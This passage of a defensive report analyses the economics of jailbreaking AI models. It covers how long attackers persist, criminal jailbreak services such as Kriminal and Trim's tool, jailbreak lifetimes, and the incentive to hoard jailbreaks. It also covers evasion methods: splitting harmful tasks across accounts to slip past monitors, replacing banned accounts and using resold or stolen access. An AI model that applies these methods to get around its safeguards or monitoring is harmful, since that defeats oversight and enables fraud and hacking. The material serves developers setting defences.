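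Safeguards affected skilled users as well. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which gave limited help. Apart from one case of copying by another laboratory, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but some misuse of those models may have gone unnoticed.

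In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how much the model had contributed to potential harm. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so developers should be careful about assuming that unskilled attackers will gain little from a jailbreak.

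These findings seem to contradict the forum study. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, whereas Hughes and colleagues found no credible forum reports of AI meaningfully improving malicious code or finding new software flaws. Google has reported that an attacker had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the exploit was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an "industrial scale".

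The contradiction arises partly because the sources measure different things. Guru and colleagues recorded what people used the model for, and their scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed. Forum members described whether AI had made them better at crime. The two kinds of evidence do agree on how attackers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the attackers the company had caught were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, and Hughes and colleagues found the same on the forums.

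### Why neither source shows the typical attacker

The forum study probably understates how persistent attackers are, and the company reports probably overstate it. Suppose 1,000 people look for a jailbreak, 990 quit after an evening and ten continue for months. The forums would contain many complaints from the 990, while a company's report would describe a few of the ten. Both could be accurate, but neither would show that 1 per cent of attackers are persistent.

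Companies choose the cases they publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable misuse it has found, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about their activities to classify, which probably excludes most people who tried two jailbreaks and left. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that outsiders usually cannot check the data. Companies may also miss the most careful attackers, so their reports could understate persistence in some respects. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each company may see only part of an operation.

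A developer could get better evidence from its own logs by measuring how many attempts people make after their first blocked request. It would have to treat banned accounts separately from those that quit. Suppose it follows 100 accounts, and 60 stop within ten attempts. It then bans 20 of the remaining 40, and ten of the last 20 stop before their fiftieth attempt. Only ten accounts reach 50 attempts, but the banned users could not continue. Half of the users who could continue did, so a better estimate of the share who would reach 50 attempts without bans is half of 40 per cent, or 20 per cent.

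Even 20 per cent may be too low, because the developer is likely to ban the most determined users first, and some people will continue with a new account or another model. The logs will also include researchers and curious users with no criminal purpose, and the developer should exclude them from the analysis where it can identify them.

### Ranges for novices and sellers

Until developers publish such figures, the forum evidence supports rough ranges for two of the four types of attacker. Nobody has directly measured the time attackers spend, so the ranges below are judgements based on small earnings and short jailbreak lifetimes. They assume an attacker's labour is worth $15 an hour.

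| Attacker | Time spent on one search | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forum novice | Less than an hour to 20 hours | Up to $300, nearly all of it labour |
| Seller of criminal services | 20 to 200 hours | $300 to $3,000, including labour |
| Well-funded team | No range supported | No range supported |
| Person or group seeking mass harm | No range supported | No range supported |

The lower end of the range for novices assumes someone who tries a few borrowed jailbreaks and gives up. The upper end assumes someone who searches until the cost equals what a $300-a-week scheme would earn before the jailbreak stopped working. Novices will probably spend little cash, since many forum members ask for free access or cheap accounts.

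A seller working alone might earn a similar amount, which gives the lower end of the second range. The upper end is close to the average price of an exploit package on RuMarket, the Russian forum that Allodi studied. To recover $3,000 within a week, a seller would need 150 customers paying $20 each. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes forum threads that mention short-lived services and disputes over quality, so perhaps few sellers reach that number. A seller whose jailbreak lasts for months could recover the cost of a much longer search.

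These ranges can be used to judge which attackers a test represents. The 183 participants in Anthropic's bug bounty averaged about 16 hours each, near the top of the range for novices, although they were probably more skilled than novices. At most 15 of them could have worked 200 hours, because the total was about 3,000. The bounty was therefore a reasonable test of novices' persistence but a limited test of sellers'. Both ranges should rise if criminals start to earn more from jailbroken models than they did up to mid-2026.

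The company reports give examples of persistence by well-funded teams but no upper limit. An organisation that tried 12,000 techniques might have tried 100,000 if the first 12,000 had failed. There is even less evidence about people seeking mass harm. The biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. For both types of attacker, a developer has to base the threshold on the resources they could have, because no one has observed when they give up.

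## How sharing, resale and patching change the cost per attacker

The ranges for novices and sellers apply to people who search for a jailbreak themselves, but many attackers will use one that somebody else found. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak pays the search cost once, and each further copy costs almost nothing. If C is the search cost and M people use the jailbreak, the cost per user is:

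C / M

Suppose a search costs $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the two models that withstood its test. The cost per person is $71 if 200 people use the resulting jailbreak and about $7 if 2,000 do. Comparing the full search cost with one attacker's budget therefore makes sense only if that attacker cannot get the jailbreak from anyone else.

C/M is an average, and users rarely share the cost equally. Someone who posts a jailbreak for free bears the whole cost, while a seller tries to recover it from customers. Later users also have to pay for access to the model, including replacements for banned accounts. If access costs each of them an amount a, the cost per attacker is C/M + a. Sharing reduces only C/M. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore mainly deters the first user, but account bans and identity checks raise a, so they can still deter later users.

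Sharing also increases the number of attackers who get through. Suppose ten people each put in a tenth of the effort it takes, on average, to find a jailbreak, so that each has a 9.5 per cent chance of success. If they don't share what they find, about one of them gets through on average. If the first to succeed tells the other nine, the average rises to more than six. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent either way, so sharing among people who are already searching matters more for fraud than for a single catastrophic attack. The greater danger for a catastrophic attack is that a jailbreak reaches somebody who would never have searched for one.

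M also depends on the kind of harm. Jailbreaks for fraud and hacking have thousands of potential buyers, while very few people want help with a biological weapon. A seller who advertised to those few would also risk attracting the police. But if a jailbreak sold to fraudsters also works for biology, it could reach them through the larger market.

### Why wide use shortens a jailbreak's life

Every additional user gives the developer another chance to notice the jailbreak and block it. A simple model shows how far this offsets the savings from sharing. Let b be the daily chance that a jailbreak stops working even if nobody uses it, because of a model update, for example. Let d be the extra daily chance of detection that each user adds. If both are small and constant, then:

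average lifetime in days = 1 / (b + M × d)

cost per user per day = C × (b/M + d)

The table uses invented figures: a search cost of $3,000, an average lifetime of one year for an unused jailbreak, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection per user per day.

| Users | Average lifetime | Cost per user | Cost per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 days | $3,000 | $11.22 |
| 10 | 79 days | $300 | $3.82 |
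| 100 | 10 days | $30 | $3.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | $3 | $3.01 |

As the number of users grows, the cost per user keeps falling, but so does the time each user gets before the patch. The cost per day of use cannot fall below C × d, which is $3 here. A seller who charged each customer $1 a day would never recover the cost of this search, however many customers signed up, because more customers would bring the patch sooner.

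For volume harms, the cost per day matters most, because a fraudster needs the jailbreak to keep working. Better monitoring raises d and so raises the minimum cost per day. For single-event harms, the cost per user matters more. Somebody who needs a week of help with a weapon can use a jailbreak shared by 100 people, at $30 per user. Monitoring then helps only if it catches that person or ends the jailbreak within the week.

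The model assumes that all users are equally careful and that the developer patches a jailbreak as soon as it detects one. One careless user could end a jailbreak that would have lasted for months among a hundred careful users, and slower patching would lengthen every lifetime in the table.

### Services on sale in 2026

In 2026, security companies described four services that sold, or planned to sell, AI to criminals. Cato Networks followed a forum member called Trim, ThreatDown analysed a website called Kriminal, Sophos tested a service called Luciferus, and Positive Technologies studied the leaked source code of a service it did not name.

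| Service | Underlying model | Price | Users | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim's AI Pentest Checker | Claude Opus 4.8, with GLM-5 for reports | None reported; free keys for the first 50 testers | None reported | The seller's forum posts |
| Kriminal | Mainly Grok | $12.99 to $99 a month, or 10 cents a message | More than 2,300 active, by its own count | The website's code |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen, an open-weight model | $35 to $75 a month on a forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | None reported | The advertisement and a test request |
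| Unnamed service | Mistral, an open-weight model | Not reported; such services cost $60 to $700 | More than 4,000 registered, about 200 paying | Leaked source code |

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) describes how a threat actor called Trim went from sharing a jailbreak to marketing a product in 100 days. On 13 March, Trim posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude to a Russian-language crime forum, with the stated aim of earning the members' trust. On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated tool that scans websites for weaknesses, and asked for partners to help make money from it. Maor calls the tool commercially deployed but reports no price and no paying customer, so the case doesn't show that the tool earned anything.

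The operators of Kriminal, an AI chat service, advertised it as their own uncensored model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code lists xAI, the developer of Grok, as the main supplier for all chats and links to the page where the operators top up their credit. When researchers asked the service which model it was, it identified itself as Grok. The code also lists Claude, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that the link to Claude is less certain because the code does not show how Kriminal obtained access.

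Kriminal appears to be a small business, judging by its own statistics. Its operators claimed on the website that more than 2,300 active users had sent more than 18,400 messages, or about eight each, although the cheapest paid plan allows around 200 a month. At ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in about $1,840. Subscriptions may have brought in more, since customers pay whether or not they use their allowance, but most users had probably tried the free version and left. The operators could also have inflated both numbers.

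ThreatDown argues that services like Kriminal are resilient because each supplier sees only part of the operation. That makes the website hard to shut down, but the jailbreak is more exposed because xAI receives every request to Grok and may be able to recognise the jailbreak they share. Banning the few accounts behind the service would cut off all its customers at once.

Luciferus, an AI service advertised on a hacking forum, may not depend on a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the findings of Sophos, which discovered the advertisement on 24 August. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen. If the seller runs a model without safeguards on their own computers, no provider can patch it, so the seller never has to search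 for another jailbreak. The cheapest plan supplied code when Sophos requested a simple piece of malware, but the researchers did not run it.

Only the unnamed service has a count of paying customers that does not come from an advertisement. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, analysed the service's leaked code with researchers from ITMO University. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), the service ran an ordinary open model with instructions to pretend it was unrestricted. It answered from publicly available security articles, and the port scanning and virus generation it advertised did not exist.

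About 5 per cent of registered users had paid. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions to such services at $20 to $50. If all 200 customers had paid that much in the same month, the service would have earned $4,000 to $10,000. A seller with that income could afford a $3,000 search if the jailbreak lasted a month. If it lasted a week, the seller would earn about $900 to $2,300 in that time, which would not cover the search.

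These prices are a poor guide to what a jailbreak costs. The unnamed service did not sell one, and Luciferus probably did not either. Kriminal's price includes the model's usage fees, web search and anonymous payment. ThreatDown found that other storefronts, including WormGPT and Xanthorox, also relied on services from legitimate technology companies. ReliaQuest, another security company, considers abusing an existing model far more realistic for most criminals than building one, and ThreatDown's finding fits that view.

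Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. ThreatDown's page on Kriminal advertises a longer report, which gives readers "six months to prepare". These companies are also less likely to notice an effective service that sells only to trusted customers. Their observations of prices and code are more reliable than their conclusions about how dangerous the services are. None of them counted successful attacks by the services' customers, so nobody can calculate from these cases how much crime a resold jailbreak makes possible.

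### How fraud weakens the market

A buyer cannot easily tell a working jailbreak service from a fake before paying. Suppose a working service is worth $40 a month to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing, and half the sellers are frauds. A sensible buyer will pay no more than $20 a month. A seller who needs $30 a month per buyer to cover the cost of new jailbreaks has to leave the market, while a fraudster with almost no costs can stay. The share of fakes rises, buyers offer even less, and more honest sellers leave. Economists call this a market for lemons.

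Fraud of this kind is common on crime forums. Sophos has documented several types of scam that criminals run against one another, and how they police themselves. Forums can ban cheats, as RuMarket did, and sellers can build a reputation by giving something away. This is probably why Trim offered a free tutorial and test keys, and Kriminal offered a free plan.

Proving that the product works is riskier for jailbreak sellers than for sellers of stolen cards or ordinary malware. The AI developer's investigators can use a free trial too, and every demonstration runs on the developer's computers. If a seller hands over the jailbreak itself, the first customer can resell it or post it for free. Selling access through a website is safer because it hides the jailbreak and lets the seller replace it after a patch. The jailbreak doesn't always stay hidden, though. When ThreatDown's researchers asked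 Kriminal for its hidden instructions, it output them in full.

Fraud raises the cost for a stranger who wants to buy. Suppose a month's access costs $50 and only one seller in five is honest, an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one. A buyer who picks sellers at random would then spend $250 on average to get a service that works. That is within the range of FAR.AI's estimates for searching the two weaker models, so a moderately skilled attacker might do just as well alone. Fraud also doesn't prevent sharing between friends or within a gang, so its presence in public markets doesn't justify assuming that M is 1.

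### How long a secret software exploit lasts

A developer can patch a jailbreak only after learning of it, so how long it works depends partly on how often other people find the same weakness. The best data on this question come from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no published fix. The records came from a private group of researchers, code-named BUSBY in the study.

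Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 of these exploits. An exploit's life began when the group first found the flaw and ended when an outsider disclosed it or the software's maker patched it. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have underestimated how long exploits last. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which counts a flaw still secret after six years as having lasted at least that long.

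The exploits had a median lifetime of 5.07 years (95 per cent confidence interval 3.71 to 7.55 years) and an estimated average lifetime of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted 1.51 years or less, and a quarter lasted 9.53 years or more. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predicted a long or short life, including the type of flaw and whether the software's code was public, but found no statistically significant difference.

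The 6.9-year average depends on an exponential curve, which assumes that an exploit's chance of dying is the same at every age. It implies a half-life of about 4.8 years, close to the measured median. The curve also predicts that a quarter of exploits will die within two years, but a quarter died within a year and a half, so new exploits were somewhat more fragile than the curve predicts.

To measure rediscovery, Ablon and Bogart calculated how much of a stockpile of exploits would become public if its owner checked it at regular intervals and removed those already public. The median loss was 5.76 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. If the owner removed nothing, the loss was about 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

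An average lifetime of 6.9 years implies a loss of 13 to 14 per cent a year, which seems to conflict with the yearly figure. The two calculations cover different sets of exploits, because the lifetime estimate leaves out 80 of the 207, including those in software that nobody maintains. Losses also varied widely from year to year, and the yearly figure is a median, which gives little weight to the worst years.

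The group also bought nine exploits, seven of which became public after an average of about 1.4 years. Their shorter life may be because more people knew about them from the start, but sellers may also prefer to sell exploits they expect to lose soon, and seven cases are too few to tell.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures public disclosure rather than secret rediscovery by an adversary. For jailbreaks, the relevant event is discovery by the model's developer, who can patch the weakness without telling anyone.

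### Why jailbreaks probably last less long

Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code for unrelated reasons. Less often, another researcher found the same vulnerability. Nobody they spoke to believed that a customer had exposed an exploit by using it, although developers seldom learn how customers use what they buy. A jailbreak is probably most at risk when it is used, because the provider can inspect every request.

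AI developers change their systems faster than most software companies. They replace whole models within months and can update classifiers in between. Either change can disable a jailbreak that the developer has never seen. Ablon and Bogart found a similar pattern in software, where 21 exploits no longer worked on the latest version of a product but still worked on older ones. A jailbreak can likewise keep working on an old model until the provider withdraws that model.

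Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often too. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the rediscovery rate they found was low partly because private exploit developers and public bug hunters looked for different flaws with different methods. People searching for jailbreaks often start from the same published techniques, so a developer's red team has a reasonable chance of finding what an attacker has found.

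However, a jailbreak can be harder to remove completely than a software flaw. Programmers can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, whereas retraining a model or classifier to block one jailbreak may leave close variants working. Maor reports, for example, that Trim's June product used techniques that Trim had published in March and had been refining since. If so, the underlying ideas were still useful 100 days after publication, even if the original versions had stopped working. A developer that records how long jailbreaks keep working should therefore track the exact jailbreak and its variants separately.

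### When it pays to hold a jailbreak back

An attacker who expects better models soon may gain more by saving a jailbreak than by using it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, models this choice and argues that current safeguards may look stronger than they are, because developers see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal.

In the model, an attacker has found a jailbreak and must decide how many months, D, to wait before using it. Two quantities determine the answer. The half-life h is the number of months after which an unused jailbreak has a 50 per cent chance of still working. The doubling time t is how long it takes for models' capabilities to double. Each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Multiplying the value of a working jailbreak by the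 chance that it still works gives:

value of waiting D months = (1 + D/t) × 2^(−D/h)

To find the best delay, compare what another month adds with what it puts at risk. Waiting increases the value of a working jailbreak at a rate of 1/t per month. The monthly risk of losing it is (ln 2)/h, where ln 2 is about 0.693, and the amount at stake is 1 + D/t. The attacker should wait until the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

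1/t = (ln 2)/h × (1 + D/t)

Solving for D gives:

best delay = h/(ln 2) − t, or zero if this is negative

The essay takes t to be 4.3 months, citing METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The table shows the results for several half-lives. The last row uses the median from Ablon and Bogart's study.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
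|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | None | – | 1.0 times |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |
| 5.07 years | 7 years | 39% | 7.9 times |

If a jailbreak's half-life is below about three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. The seven-year delay in the last row is unrealistic because nobody can plan around models that far ahead, and a jailbreak is unlikely to survive that many model generations.

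The author acknowledges that value might level off in some domains or grow faster than the model assumes. The model also leaves out impatience. Suppose the attacker discounts future gains by a rate δ per month, as criminals do in Allodi and colleagues' model of exploit development. The best delay then becomes:

1 / ((ln 2)/h + δ) − t

A discount rate of 5 per cent a month cuts the delay from 13 months to 5 if the half-life is 12 months. At 20 per cent a month, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. A small seller who needs this month's income, or who expects a rival to reach the customers first, may well be that impatient, but an intelligence agency with a steady budget probably isn't.

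Whether an attacker gains by saving a jailbreak also depends on the cost of replacing it. In the essay's model, an attacker who uses a jailbreak now has nothing left for later, but a real attacker could search again. Suppose the jailbreak would earn 1 unit today. With the 12-month half-life, saving it for 13 months is worth 1.9 units on average. An attacker who uses it now earns 1 unit and could earn about 4 more with a new jailbreak in 13 months, minus the cost of finding it. Using it now and searching again is therefore better unless the search costs more than about 3.1 units. Hoarding makes little sense for a jailbreak that costs $200 to replace. It is more plausible for the best-protected models, where a replacement might take months of work or be impossible to find.

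The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone hoards jailbreaks, but its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, by analogy with governments and companies that stockpile software exploits. Some skilled groups may also not have started searching because current models are too weak to be useful to them. In either case, a quiet period after release would be poor evidence that the safeguards can withstand well-funded teams, though better evidence about novices and small sellers, who have little reason to wait.

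A developer can reduce the reward for waiting by shortening the half-life of jailbreaks, for example by changing its classifiers often and unpredictably. Attackers would then have to use their jailbreaks sooner, on less capable models, where each use does less damage and gives the developer a chance to learn from it.

### Do unused jailbreaks outlast shared ones?

Most jailbreaks on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied stopped working within about a week. Those jailbreaks were heavily used, so we can infer almost nothing from them about how long a secret, unused one would last. If it also stopped working within about a week, holding it back would be pointless.

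In the earlier formula, the average lifetime is 1/(b + M × d), so a lifetime of seven days means that b + M × d is about 0.14 per day. If 140 users each add a daily risk of 0.001, their use alone accounts for nearly all of this. An unused jailbreak could then last about a year on average (b = 0.003) or about ten years (b = 0.0003), and forum members would notice no difference in how long the shared one lasted. If the shared jailbreak had only five such users, b would have to be about 0.135, and an unused one would last little more than a week on average. Hughes and colleagues did not count users, so we cannot tell from their evidence which case applies.

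FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok suggest that a model update can eliminate jailbreaks in one domain, such as biology, but leave many in others. The comparison doesn't reliably show what happens to unused jailbreaks, because other people may have been using the same public techniques between the two versions.

Developers could measure the lifetime of unused jailbreaks more directly by saving old versions of the model and classifiers and running each newly discovered jailbreak against them. If a jailbreak discovered in June also works on every version since February, updates failed to close that weakness for at least four months. Developers could instead keep a set of known jailbreaks unpatched and see how long each one lasts, but that would leave real weaknesses open.

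A developer could estimate rediscovery by comparing its own findings with those of an outside team working separately. If the outside team finds 20 jailbreaks in three months and the developer's team has also found five of them, the developer would probably discover about a quarter of an attacker's secret jailbreaks in that time. The estimate is too high if both teams favour easy jailbreaks and attackers find more obscure ones.

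Suppose that 80 per cent of unused jailbreaks survive three months of updates, and that the developer independently finds and patches a quarter of the survivors. Then 60 per cent last three months, which gives a half-life of about four months. The essay's formula implies that a patient attacker would do best to wait about seven weeks. Updates and rediscovery together would have to eliminate about half of all secret jailbreaks every three months to remove the incentive to wait.

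## Where blocked attackers go: other models and new accounts

An attacker who cannot find a jailbreak, or whose jailbreak has stopped working, can also switch to another model, so whether a search is worthwhile depends on the cheapest option that is good enough for the task. FAR.AI estimated that a cyber jailbreak cost $206 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. Doubling the Fable cost would not deter an attacker who can manage with Grok. An attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed does not need to search for a jailbreak.

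Attackers need more capable models for some tasks than for others. An attacker who wants scam messages in fluent English can choose among dozens of models, while one looking for an unknown flaw in well-defended software may have only two or three.

### What happens to the attackers a safeguard turns away

When a developer strengthens its safeguards, some attackers give up, some move to a rival's model and some settle for a weaker tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people use a developer's model for hacking and 40 succeed. After the change, 30 give up, 50 move to an equally capable rival with weak safeguards, where 40 per cent still succeed, and 20 use an open-weight model, where 20 per cent succeed. Total successes fall by 40 per cent, from 40 to 24, but the developer's logs would show a fall to zero because the remaining successes all happen on other models.

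If the rival then also strengthened its safeguards, and the 50 attackers using its model moved to the open-weight model, the total would drop to 14. If only the rival had strengthened its safeguards, the total would have stayed the same, because all 100 attackers were using the first developer's model. A developer that looks only at the immediate effect of its own safeguards may undervalue them, because they also make a rival's later improvements more effective.

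Developers can't easily tell whether blocked attackers have given up or gone elsewhere, because detected misuse would drop either way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

### Uplift over a weak, unguarded model

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives an attacker over the best alternative. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and wants help from a strong model that has them:

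uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes by attacking the strong model, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when simply asked. Uplift measures the same advantage as g, the extra profit per use, but in success rates instead of money.

If the weak model already completes 80 per cent of the tasks, the strong one can add at most 20 percentage points. Many public test sets are about this easy. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the weapons and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and most models scored above 80 per cent, including fairly weak ones. A successful jailbreak on such a question shows that a safeguard failed, but the attacker may have gained nothing they couldn't have got from a free model.

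To measure uplift, the researchers needed harder questions. They had a model write thousands of candidates and kept those for which several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained versions of Claude refused to give it, and weak open-weight models usually got it wrong. About 1 per cent passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. Because the researchers selected questions that weak models fail, their results show that large uplift is possible, but not how many steps of a real weapons project are this hard. They also treated the strong models' agreement as proof that an answer was correct, although the models could all make the same mistake.

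Attackers can sometimes avoid refusals by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. A strong model answers the parts, and a weak model combines the answers. When asked a set of biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3 per cent right. With the most effective form of splitting, the attacker got 50.6 per cent right. The uplift over using the weak model alone is smaller than the gap between these figures, because the weak model alone scored close to chance. The uplift was also smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology questions.

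An open-weight model can therefore replace a guarded model or make it more useful to an attacker. Splitting a task is also harder to detect than an ordinary jailbreak. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, a standard filter rated the harmful one as more suspicious 71 per cent of the time for jailbreaks and 60 per cent for split tasks, where guessing would give 50. Reviewing each user's most suspicious prompts together raised a larger model's figure from 71 to 86 per cent, but this works only if the provider can link the prompts to one user. If an attacker spreads the parts over several accounts or providers, the prompts in any one place may not be enough to reveal the task.

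### How useful the substitutes are for fraud

For some crimes, a small open-weight model may already be the better choice. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published tests of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts that followed a fraud from planning to reaching more victims. An automated judge used a scale developed with law enforcement experts to score more than 20,000 answers from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them.

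Across all models, 88.5 per cent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning that the material was ready to use. The share scoring 4 or more was 22.5 per cent for two "uncensored" open-weight models, which third parties had retrained to stop refusing. Both were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, so their lack of refusals mattered more than their capability.

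The uncensored models had a smaller advantage on a second scale, which measured how much useful information an answer brought together. They reached its upper levels in 10.7 per cent of answers, compared with 7.5 per cent for all models. When the prompts gave an innocent reason for the request, one Mistral model with its original safeguards was predicted to score higher on this scale than the uncensored Llama. A fraudster might therefore get a finished message from an uncensored model but better research from a guarded one.

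AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures suggest that the two uncensored models produced only some of these answers. They made up about one in 15 of the configurations tested and, if each configuration produced the same number of answers, supplied about a quarter of the ready-to-use material. The rest came from models that still had their original safeguards, however weak those were.

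Simple jailbreaks added almost nothing. Jailbreak instructions had no measurable effect, and giving an innocent reason for the requests raised the average usability score by 0.86 points but seldom produced ready-to-use material. Mai and colleagues did not use skilled red-teamers or adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so their results indicate what a forum novice might get from a few easy attempts, but not what an experienced seller might get. The results also cover only text from models available in 2025, whereas much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. The researchers relied on experts' judgement of what an unaided web search would find, rather than comparing the models with actual searches.

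With those limits, the results suggest that g is small for a fraudster who wants text. Downloading an uncensored model takes less effort than 20 hours of searching for a jailbreak, and the model keeps working.

### What a banned account costs

Attackers who keep trying a guarded model may lose accounts along the way. Each attempt then has an expected cost of:

query price + probability of a ban × cost of a replacement account

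The table starts with the hypothetical search from the discussion of FAR.AI's prices, in which an attacker makes 1,750 attempts at 2 cents each and pays $35 in fees. It adds the cost of replacement accounts at three prices.

| Cost of a replacement account | No bans | 1% chance of a ban per attempt | 10% chance of a ban per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $35 | $40 | $81 |
| $4.93 | $35 | $121 | $898 |
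| $40 | $35 | $735 | $7,035 |

Frequent bans barely matter if a new account costs 26 cents, but if it costs $40, they make the search about 200 times as expensive. A developer therefore gains most by combining good detection with accounts that are hard to replace.

The two lower prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which tracks what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that most websites require for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. These averages cover more than 500 platforms of all kinds, so the price for an AI service could differ.

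Vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards, each of which can open accounts on hundreds of platforms. Some vendors use virtual numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms now block. Better verifications need physical SIM cards and large banks of phones. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If each try costs 26 cents, a working account costs $1.24 from the first provider and at most 29 cents from the second.

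*Free tokens for sale*, from the login security company Okta, reports the $40 as an asking price for an account with an AI video service. The seller had a history of cheating customers and the offer was a ruse, so the figure is weak evidence of what a working account costs. Identity checks should push the price well above that of a text message. Okta notes that Anthropic began asking some new users for a government document and a live selfie in April 2026. Attackers can get around such checks too. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms and the exploitation of people who provide biometric data.

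Labour can cost more than the phone number. At $15 an hour, ten minutes spent setting up an account adds $2.50, almost ten times the American price of a text-message check. But some new accounts come with free credit. In July 2026, Amazon was offering new customers $100 to spend on services that included AI models such as Claude. An attacker who can open such accounts for $5 each may gain more in credit than they spend replacing a banned account, as long as the credit lasts long enough to be useful.

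The formula treats every ban as separate. A provider that links accounts through a payment card or device can close several at once, and the attacker then has to pay more than one replacement fee. The provider may also find the jailbreak while investigating, which would force the attacker to search for a new one.

### Resold and hijacked access

Attackers can also use a service that manages the accounts for them. Poison Claude, a service that Okta investigated, opens or buys accounts with free credit, pools them and passes customers' requests to Claude. It charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, and a configuration error revealed 872 active users. Similar services in China sell Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access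 at 90% off*). Many customers of the Chinese services are probably ordinary developers who cannot buy access directly, so the size of this market is a poor guide to the amount of crime.

Resale undermines a threshold stated in dollars, because FAR.AI's estimates assume that attackers pay official prices. At a tenth of those prices, the lower bound of $14,200 for the best-protected models becomes $1,420, which a seller of criminal services might well spend. A ban also costs each customer little, because the reseller replaces the account and spreads the expense across customers. Resale also mixes many people's requests in one account, which makes it harder for the provider to follow a single attacker.

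Buyers take risks as well. Some resellers advertise a leading model and supply a cheaper one, so an attacker could spend days perfecting a jailbreak against the wrong model. Resellers can also read every prompt, and some sell the prompts they collect, so anyone who has found a valuable jailbreak has good reason not to send it through them.

Stolen access can be cheaper still. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released for free in August 2026. The data contained 24 working access keys for AI services and 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic. A token lets a thief use an account without the password, although the provider or the victim's employer may detect and block this. One organisation whose access had been stolen received a bill of nearly $1 million.

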